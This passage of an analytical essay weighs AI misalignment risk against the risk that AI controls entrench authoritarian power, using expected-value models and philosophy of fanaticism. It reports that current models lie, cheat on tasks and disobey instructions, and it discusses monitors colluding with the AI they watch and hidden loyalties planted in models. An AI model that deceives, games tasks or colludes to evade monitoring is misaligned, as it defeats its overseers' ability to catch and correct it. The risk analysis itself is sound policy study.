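| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | About 23% |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
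| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |

The table's estimates can't be used to rank the two dangers, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, and nonplus's figure leaves out the worlds where alignment fails. They do show that thoughtful people give each danger a probability from a few per cent to a few tens of per cent, with some estimates well below or well above that range. AI could also go badly in ways that fit neither catastrophe. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI or Harvard, guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" of many failures with no single cause.

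### What do current models show?

The same essay is fairly reassuring about today's systems. They lie, cheat on tasks and disobey instructions, but their failures are usually related to the task they were given. A model might follow the letter of a request but miss its purpose, or break a common-sense rule to finish the task. The author sees little sign of models pretending to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, and calls this pattern "bounded misalignment". The author doesn't attribute it to a lack of ability. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture with reasoning that ran to 125 pages even in summary, so it could clearly carry out a long plan.

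If misalignment stays bounded, developers can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor independently catches half of all failures, five monitors would miss only about 3%. But if the monitors are all colluding with the system they watch, adding more monitors doesn't help.

The essay does not rule out that more capable models will secretly pursue their own goals, and predicts that this will become harder to test for as models grow stronger and more aware of their situation. Even bounded misalignment could do great harm if people relied on AI for high-stakes work, such as helping to build its successors. Misalignment could grow or shrink as that work goes on. The essay is optimistic that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough in the problem, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this yet.

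Observations of current models aren't enough to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Current models may have caused none partly because they aren't yet capable of it, and that limit will disappear as they improve. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore only weak evidence that alignment training will work on future systems.

### How much could controls reduce misalignment risk?

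Carlsmith's steps can help estimate a control's effect. Extra years of safety research might make aligned systems easier to build, and licensing might keep some dangerous systems out of use. If a control halved the 40% chance that alignment is much harder, and changed nothing else, his 5% would fall to about 2.6%. For someone who puts the total risk at 50%, a control that halved it would remove 25 percentage points. So two people can agree about how well a control works and still disagree about whether it is worth its political dangers.

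The gain from controls could also be smaller than it looks. A control that stops careful companies but misses a hidden project might leave the least careful developers in the lead. And a pause achieves little if researchers can't use the time, which is why Carlsmith wants them to keep access to advanced systems.

Solving alignment would raise the risk that a few people take control, because obedient AI is useful to rulers. If the chance of superintelligence is again 80%, and failing to align it always leads to catastrophe, then raising the chance of solving alignment by 10 percentage points would remove 8 points of misalignment risk. It would also add about 1.8 points to the risk that a few people take control, if nonplus's 23% held in the additional cases where superintelligence is aligned. This excludes any risk from the power that the safety controls themselves give to officials.

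### Would controls make entrenched control more likely?

No study has measured how much strong AI controls would raise or lower the chance of entrenched authoritarian rule. Published forecasts give one figure for the future the forecasters expect and don't compare a world with controls to one without. People who claim to know whether controls would raise or lower the chance are relying on arguments about how the effect would work.

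Controls could raise the risk of authoritarian rule by strengthening the people most likely to abuse AI. On nonplus's figures, heads of government are a bigger danger than company leaders, and a president who can withhold a licence can offer one in exchange for a company's secret cooperation. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* adds that courts and legislatures have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI. It also raises the concern that restrictions could leave advanced AI to a select few, when the press and ordinary citizens need it to keep watch on the government. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI is a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. A licensing system that kept the best models for officials would leave AI available for repression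 but make it less useful to activists.

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan thought centralisation would make lasting world totalitarianism much more likely. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it fell to one. These figures are also guesses. They are a strong argument against a control that needs a world government to run it, but a much weaker one against most others, such as an inspection treaty between sovereign states, which would leave the number of countries unchanged.

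The risk also grows the longer a control lasts. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that someone captured it permanently, the cumulative chance would be about 5% after ten years and 18% after forty. Safety researchers would probably make their most valuable progress early in a pause, so extending one could add political risk at a steady rate while bringing less and less benefit.

### Could controls make it less likely?

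Advocates reply that the race itself helps concentrate power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to the argument that America must build superintelligence first because whoever has it could defeat any army. If that is true, they point out, the few people who control the system could also defeat everyone else in their own country. Those people would also have developed it quickly and in secret, so the public would have had no say in how it worked. Winning the race against China could therefore end American democracy. An agreement that stopped both countries from racing would remove this danger along with much of the misalignment risk.

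Their argument depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a sudden and overwhelming advantage. If AI improves gradually and spreads to many countries, no one gets that much power from winning the race, so a treaty prevents less harm, but there is also less reason to race.

Slower development would give institutions time to prepare as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them before AI progress accelerates. Before the army buys military AI, legislators could decide whose orders it must follow, and courts could learn to use AI at closer to the executive's speed. Hadshar's worry that people won't understand what is happening until it is too late would also be less serious if the changes took ten years instead of one. But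 the extra time would help everyone, including a president who wants to install loyal AI in the civil service over the same ten years.

Controls could also restrain company leaders, but even a perfect check on them would remove only about 8 of nonplus's 23 points. That figure is low partly because governments can already stop a company. Letting governments see what companies are doing may keep it low, but giving governments much more power over companies could increase the larger risk from heads of government.

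### What if only democracies hold back?

Carlsmith's warning about one-sided restraint matters because one of nonplus's two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and argues that export controls can only buy time unless America and its allies expand their own capacity.

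China has about a fifth as much capacity in large AI clusters as the United States, according to Gomes' figures. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers continued with their existing chips, I roughly calculate that the Chinese developers would catch up in about 19 months at the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, or about 8 months at Ho's faster rate. New Chinese data centres would shorten that time. The United States might therefore keep its lead through a brief pause, but it would probably lose it by holding back alone for several years.

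In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders are 90% confident that they could control a superintelligence. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. They would race, accepting a 10% risk to humanity to avoid a 20% risk to their country. A treaty with good inspections could reverse that choice if it reduced the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10%. The chance wouldn't have to fall that far if the leaders also counted the risk that racing would cause a war or a coup at home.

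The strongest argument depends on the safety control. Published safety plans and audits probably have little effect on the risk of entrenched control. A verified agreement between the United States and China could plausibly lower that risk by preventing an autocracy from pulling ahead and slowing the race that favours secrecy. A slowdown by democracies alone and a single national project both seem more likely to raise it. *AI-enabled coups* advises governments to avoid a single national project unless they need it to reduce other risks. National licensing is the hardest to judge, because it weakens company leaders but strengthens presidents, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

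### What evidence would help?

Researchers could improve on this fairly cheaply by having a panel of forecasters read a detailed description of one control and estimate the chance of each catastrophe with and without it. Randomly varying the wording would show how much the answers depended on it. The results would still be opinions, but they would address the right quantity, which is the control's effect on each risk. They would also show whether people who disagree about controls disagree about the starting risks or about the controls' effects.

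Direct evidence will come more slowly. As state AI laws take effect, researchers can check whether officials are harsher on companies that criticise them than on companies that support them. Governments could let outside teams plant hidden loyalties in test models and count how many the auditors find. A trial inspection of a few American and Chinese data centres would show whether a treaty could give each side enough confidence to hold back. The gap between the leading developers is also worth tracking. If it grows from a few months to a year while AI takes over more of the research, the danger Cotra describes will be much more serious, whether or not any government has adopted controls.

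## What does expected value say when one policy moves both risks?

Nobody has measured how much a strong AI control would change either risk, but expected value can show which combinations of changes would make a control worth adopting. Let *M* be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe and *E* the probability of entrenched control. If a misalignment catastrophe counts as one unit of loss, entrenched control counts as *r* units, where *r* is the badness ratio. The expected loss under any policy is then

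*M* + *r* × *E* + *D*,

where *D* is the harm from delaying AI's benefits. A delay that does as much harm as one extra percentage point of misalignment risk has a *D* of one point. Comparing the losses with and without a control gives a decision rule. The control is worth adopting when

fall in *M* > *r* × rise in *E* + *D*.

Suppose a licensing law would lower *M* by 3 points, raise *E* by 2 and cause a delay that adds half a point of loss. Someone who sets *r* at 1 would support the law, because it removes 3 points of loss and adds 2.5. Someone who agrees about all the probabilities but sets *r* at 1.5 would oppose it, because by that weighting it adds 3.5. If a control lowers both *M* and *E*, as advocates hope a treaty against racing would, it would be a mistake only if the delay added more loss than those reductions removed.

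### Three levels of control

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works, and they leave delay out for now.

| Policy | Misalignment risk | Risk of entrenched control | Loss if *r* = 0.2 | Loss if *r* = 1 | Loss if *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light controls | 10% | 5% | 11 | 15 | 35 |
| Moderate controls | 6% | 6% | 7.2 | 12 | 36 |
| Strict controls | 4% | 12% | 6.4 | 16 | 64 |

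The best policy depends on *r*. Moving from light to moderate controls removes 4 points of misalignment risk and adds 1 point of entrenchment risk, so it reduces expected harm if *r* is below 4. Moving from moderate to strict controls removes only 2 more points of misalignment risk and adds 6 of entrenchment risk, so it reduces expected harm only if *r* is below one third. Moderate controls are therefore best for seven of the ten average badness ratios calculated earlier for different moral views and kinds of ruler, because those seven fall between the two thresholds.

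That result depends on the assumption that moderate controls achieve most of the possible reduction in misalignment risk. Some advocates of strict controls would deny this, since a hidden project might escape milder ones. If moderate controls lowered misalignment risk only to 9.5%, they would never be the best choice. Anyone with an *r* below about 0.86 would prefer strict controls, and everyone else would prefer light ones. So two people who agree about tyranny can still disagree about strict controls, if one of them thinks milder measures would work and the other doesn't.

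Small errors could also change the conclusion. If moderate controls raised the risk of entrenchment by 4 points instead of 1, they would beat light controls only when *r* was below 1.

### Preventing an AI takeover leaves power for people to seize

Even a safety control that gave nobody new powers would make entrenched authoritarian rule more likely, because each misalignment catastrophe it prevented would leave a world that a small group might still capture.

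Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive and, as nonplus estimates, there is a 23% chance that a few people take control if alignment succeeds. If the risk of misalignment is 20%, the overall risk of entrenchment is 18.4% (23% of the remaining 80%). A control that cuts misalignment risk to 10% raises the risk of entrenchment to 20.7%, because alignment succeeds more often, but it lowers the combined risk of the two catastrophes from 38.4% to 30.7%.

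Each point of misalignment risk removed adds 0.23 points of entrenchment risk, which reduces expected harm overall unless *r* is above about 4.3. If *r* is 6, the top of its range, the formula implies that allowing a misalignment catastrophe is better than accepting the chance of a tyranny. But an *r* that high assumes AI takeover is no worse than extinction, so the conclusion could reverse if misaligned AI might also cause great suffering.

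Most strong controls would also concentrate some power, so the 23% risk would rise too. In this example, the control would do more harm than good if that risk rose above about 32% at an *r* of 1, or above 26% at an *r* of 2.

A coup might also lower the risk of AI takeover. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that if a human takeover would lose only a tenth as much of the future's value as an AI takeover, making a human takeover more likely looks good to anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10%. Another participant agreed that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, partly because the race within that country would end.

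The coup would still leave some risk of AI takeover, though, since the plotters' own AI might only seem loyal. Suppose that risk is 20% without a coup, *r* is 0.1 and nobody else would seize power. The coup would then have to cut the risk to about 11% to break even. At an *r* of 0.2, it couldn't improve the expected outcome even if it removed the risk completely. The argument therefore works only if the ruler is very mild and the AI is very reliable.

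### What delay costs people alive now

How much harm delay does depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because a safe superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live roughly 1,400 more years.

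If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The threshold is that high only if superintelligence cures ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Society could also wait while researchers make the system safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction, *g*, of the remaining risk each year. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is then

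*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. For a 50% starting risk that halves every year, *k* is about 0.69 and the expression is about 14.8, which gives a delay of 3.9 years. By then the risk is down to about 3.4%.

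*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
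| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The summary that people now living should want a delay of a few years at most is accurate for the two fastest rates of safety progress. At 10% a year, the best delay is a decade or more if the starting risk is high. The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work soon removes most of the risk. It is often short when safety work is very slow too, because waiting achieves too little.

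When safety progress is slow, the best time to launch also depends heavily on the other assumptions. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% of its remaining value each year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If extra years also matter less to someone who already has many, the best delay is 4.4 years. But when safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same three changes. The case for a delay of a few years is therefore fairly robust if safety research is productive, but the model gives little guidance if it isn't.

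The assumed death rate matters even at moderate rates of progress. Bostrom gets a yearly rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high by enough to matter. Most people alive today are far from old, and only about 0.75% of them die each year. Putting 0.75% into the formula raises the best delay for a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about 11 years. That probably overcorrects for long delays, since people's death rate would rise as they aged, but Carlsmith's figure is more realistic for a delay of a few years.

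In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people, and he doesn't claim that the results justify any particular policy.

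### When is another year worth it?

Governments would probably have to decide repeatedly whether to extend a pause. Carlsmith's threshold, a cut in misalignment risk of 0.1 to 1 percentage point, applies to each additional year. The lower figure is for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. It comes from Toby Ord's estimate that catastrophes unrelated to AI pose an existential risk of about 6% over a century, which Carlsmith rounds up to 10%, or about 0.1% a year. The higher figure is for someone who counts only people now alive.

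The rule also determines when to stop waiting. Suppose misalignment risk is down to 1% and halves every year. For someone using the 0.1-point threshold, three more years are worthwhile, because they remove 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points. A fourth would remove only about 0.06. Someone who counts only people now alive wouldn't wait at all. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who would continue a pause until there was a formal proof of safety, however slowly the risk was falling.

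*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier reached a similar result for humanity as a whole. In the model, the best time to launch is when safety is improving no faster than background risks are accumulating. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

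The background risk might change during a pause. Waiting becomes more dangerous if existing AI makes engineered pandemics easier, and less dangerous if it helps doctors save more lives. Carlsmith also expects that the first years after a safe launch might still be dangerous, in which case launching earlier would avoid less of the background risk than the rule implies.

Delay can change the choice among the three policies. Suppose moderate controls would delay superintelligence by five years and light ones wouldn't delay it. For someone concerned with humanity's survival, *D* is about 0.5 points, and moderate controls still beat light ones if *r* is below 3.5. For someone who counts only people now alive, *D* is about 3.75 points, nearly as much as the 4 points of misalignment risk that the controls remove, so moderate controls beat light ones only if *r* is below 0.25.

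Both the formula for the best delay and Carlsmith's yearly rule leave out the political risk of keeping a pause in force. If each year carried a 0.5% chance that someone captured the controls permanently, the threshold at an *r* of 1 would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Extending a pause would become hard to justify much sooner, unless the pause also made other routes to entrenched control less likely.

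The political risk depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses up its own lead, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium brings a greater risk that AI work moves into the military or that leaders use it to seize power. An international ban could avoid some of that danger if it had no exemption for national security, but enforcing it might eventually push the world towards a global totalitarian system.

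### Preparing to pause

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better evidence arrives. When a mistake would be permanent, that benefit can be worth giving something up for. This applies to both AI takeover and entrenched authoritarian rule, since neither could be undone.

Suppose *r* is 1 and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, but nobody yet knows which. A pause would cut misalignment risk from 40% to 10% if alignment is hard, but only from 2% to 1% if it is easy. In either case, it would add 8 percentage points of entrenchment risk. Leaving out the harm from delay, pausing now gains 22 points if alignment is hard and loses 7 if it is easy, for an average gain of 7.5.

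A government could instead prepare the means to pause and use them only if evidence showed that alignment was hard. With perfect evidence, the average gain would be 10 points, even if preparing added 1 point of entrenchment risk. If the evidence were right only 80% of the time, the gain would fall to 7.1 points, and pausing now would be slightly better. Preparation also fails if the evidence comes too late or the government doesn't act on it.

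Bostrom models evidence of this kind with an example in which nobody knows whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by a fifth, and the probability of failing the test equals the current risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very risky system, but one with a 20% risk would still pass a test four times out of five.

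Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming dangerous, because they can study that system and use it in the research. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right about the research, a pause today would use up political support and improve safety less than a later pause would. But companies racing to that point would find it hard to stop there, so the advice works only if someone has arranged a joint pause in advance.

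This is why Carlsmith's "building the brakes" is a different policy from braking. Officials can develop inspection tools, find out who owns the chips and negotiate the terms of a treaty while AI development continues. This preparation causes little delay and probably adds less entrenchment risk than an active pause, though how much less depends on what officials prepare. For example, teaching engineers to check that a data centre is idle gives them no power to close it, but a president with standing authority to close any data centre could use the threat of closure against a critic long before a safety emergency.

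Option value favours a pause only while people outside the government can make the government lift it. Under that condition, waiting usually keeps more choices open, because a government can lift a pause, whereas nobody may be able to undo the launch of a superintelligence. Bostrom adds that leaders might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, until a temporary pause became permanent. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body with control over timing would have no competitors.

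### What the formula leaves out

The formula's inputs are unreliable. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put the probability of catastrophe at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In the three-policy example, the choice between light and moderate controls depends on a 4-point fall in one risk and a 1-point rise in the other, both smaller than the 10-point width of Hinton's range. The formula is more useful for showing which number a disagreement depends on than for choosing a policy. People who can't agree on that number may need a different kind of decision rule.

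It also leaves out rights. A government that used AI controls to jail journalists for five years and then lost an election would add nothing to *E*, because its power didn't last. Analysts could add a term for temporary abuses, but someone who thinks it is wrong to jail an innocent person for the general good would object however much weight the term had. Averages can also obscure this kind of wrong. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple launch-or-never calculation, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would then be justified as long as the survivors lived 1,400 years. Most people see a great difference between a risk that everyone shares and a plan that sacrifices nearly everyone for the rest.

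The formula also doesn't establish who has the right to choose. According to Bostrom's analysis, people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, and giving priority to the worst-off would justify a shorter delay. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The same demand would be a problem for advocates of strong controls, since a few governments might impose those controls on billions of people who had no vote.

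In practice, the people with the most information about each risk would often be assessing their own trustworthiness, and they would have an interest in a low estimate. A company would supply much of the evidence about whether its AI was safe, and a government would judge how likely it was to abuse its own powers.

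## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss override everything else?

When people compare options by expected value, a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Huemer's calculation gave great weight to a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and someone who expects a much larger future than he did could use the same reasoning to justify almost any precaution. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept such results or change the method. The answer affects how much a government could do in the name of preventing either AI takeover or permanent tyranny.

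### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun but asks the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. On average the offer is worth 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

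If Pascal had named a much lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. This works because Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and because his doubts don't grow as fast as the promises. They do at the start, when the mugger is offering ordinary money. Pascal thinks there might be a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. If his doubts always grew at least as fast as the offers, he could safely refuse them all. But once someone claims unlimited magic powers, it's hard to say why a promise of a thousand times as many days should be a thousand times less believable.

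### What fanaticism means

Philosophers call the principle behind Pascal's decision "fanaticism". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it roughly as the claim that, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance *p* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because any *V* greater than *v*/*p* is large enough.

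*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the matching claim for losses: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that accepting the smaller loss for certain would be better than running that risk of the larger one. Disputes about AI controls mostly involve this version, because people are deciding how much privacy, money or progress to give up to avoid a possible catastrophe.

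A fanatic would give up a certain benefit for any chance of a large enough prize, however small the chance. Someone can take small chances seriously without being a fanatic. In an example from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, one charity saves one life for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor could reasonably choose the second, which saves ten lives on average, and still refuse a third charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, although it also saves ten on average.

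### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept, even though fanaticism can seem absurd. In the paper's story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

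| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

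- **Recklessness** means accepting the whole series, and is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity** means refusing some trade in which the probability falls only slightly, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitivity** means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. You could then say that every ticket is better than the one before it, but deny that the last is better than the first.

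The same problem arises for losses. Suppose a government faces a tiny risk of an extremely long catastrophe. It can make the catastrophe ten times shorter by making it very slightly more likely, which seems a good trade. After enough such trades, the government has accepted a short catastrophe that is certain to happen. If it refuses one of the trades, it accepts the risk of a far worse catastrophe to avoid a tiny increase in probability. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses even harder to defend than timidity about gains.

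### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that accepting fanaticism is better than accepting the consequences of rejecting it. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was one in a million.

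One of his arguments is about scale. If one gamble is better than another, doubling the value of every outcome in both shouldn't change that. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either deny this or accept that, at some point, an astronomical prize is no better than a trivial prize that is very slightly more likely.

Another argument concerns things that a decision can't affect. Kosonen explains a simple version with a planet about 500 light years away. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. The planet has a 10% chance of being empty and a 9% chance of having each number of happy inhabitants from one to ten. By coincidence, the risky option succeeds in exactly the cases where the planet is empty. Adding the lives you save to the lives on the planet gives these totals:

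| Choice | Chance of a total of 1 | Chance of each total from 2 to 10 | Chance of a total of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Risky | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The risky choice is clearly better here, because it only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. You can't affect the planet, so it seemingly shouldn't influence your decision. If it doesn't, the risky choice must also be better when you ignore the planet. The same construction works for any probability above zero. With a one-in-a-million chance of success, for example, a prize of slightly more than a million lives is enough.

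Wilkinson's own version uses the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Someone who rejects fanaticism will turn down certain long shots. But if they count the lives of people in the Indus Valley in the total, and are uncertain enough about how well those lives went, one of those long shots becomes better than the safe option. They also know they would turn it down again if archaeologists settled the question, whatever the answer. Wilkinson thinks it would be deeply irrational to take the gamble knowing this.

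### Russell's reply

Russell replies that the general principles behind these arguments also cause problems for fanaticism. He describes a lottery in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The lottery creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. A worse lottery has the same odds but always creates one fewer life. If distant events never matter, two copies of the better lottery, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than two copies of the worse one.

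But an extra coin flip can link the two worse lotteries. On heads, the lottery here creates one life, and the distant one creates one less than twice the number of lives the better lottery would have created. On tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right odds, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of the better lottery. The better pair would then have to be better than a pair with identical results, which is impossible. So the principle that distant events never matter can't be true in general, at least if only the number of happy lives counts.

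The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that you shouldn't prefer an option now if you wouldn't prefer it after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer. Fanatics have to break this rule too, because fanaticism makes it possible to construct a gamble that is better than every prize it can give. Whatever prize they won, they would rather exchange it for another play of the gamble.

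Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks that all the consistent views are very strange. Narrower principles, such as one that applies only to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, still support fanaticism, but it is hard to explain why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases. This uncertainty is a good reason to be wary of any AI policy that makes sense only if fanaticism is true.

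### Ways to avoid fanaticism

One solution is to put an upper limit on value, or on utility, the measure of value used to weigh risks. Each extra happy year or life would then add less than the one before, and the devil's later prizes would hardly be better than the earlier ones. The main drawback is extreme caution once an outcome is already very good. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin flip. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the limit, the first bet is better because it avoids one extra second of misery.

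A limit on value can also make decisions depend on remote events. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost no value. For losses, the limit would be on how bad things can get. This is less plausible, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem to matter less after many others.

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Part of his reasoning is that people live only once and can't repeat an unlikely gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different because many people make them and their gambles average out. His reply is weaker for extinction or permanent tyranny, because humanity couldn't try again after either one.

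But the result of ignoring tiny probabilities can depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Someone might have a 50% chance of ten happy years, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If they ignored each of these, they would ignore the whole 50% chance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent to how likely it is and how bad it would be, such as whether an accident would kill ten people or ten million.

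Tail discounting avoids the problem with descriptions. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores a small share of the probability at each end rather than individual outcomes. But it implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. It also permits bets that look nearly as fanatical. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough good can still outweigh any certain good. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to strange verdicts like these or to circular preferences.

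The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set decision theory aside when huge values lead to bad results. This is probably how most people would deal with the mugger. But governments need some independent way to tell when decision theory has failed, or officials could set it aside whenever they disliked the answer.

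### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging or to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God for the chance of an infinite reward. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan replies that the probabilities are far too large for the comparison. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and a few said 99%. Brennan guesses around 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, about the same as the share of Americans in prison or jail at any given time.

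People who work in AI safety are likely to be unusually worried, as Brennan recognises. But even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100, or about one in 260, is 38 trillion times the probability of the mugger's magic. The published estimates for entrenched control are also mostly a few per cent or more. Some or all of these figures could be badly wrong, but people who reject them need to argue about the evidence, because calling the concern Pascalian doesn't show that the probability is low.

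Wilkinson cites research suggesting that people often treat even a 1% risk as zero. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Some people who find AI risk too remote to matter may be making the same mistake.

### The chance of making a difference

A reader who works in AI safety told Brennan that a better version of the objection is that the risk of extinction may be large, but a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

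A small reduction in extinction risk can matter without any appeal to astronomical numbers. Suppose someone's career lowers the risk by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves eight of them on average, which compares well with most careers. A government has much more influence, and a law that lowers the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million people on average. Whether the charge of Pascalian reasoning is fair therefore depends partly on who is deciding.

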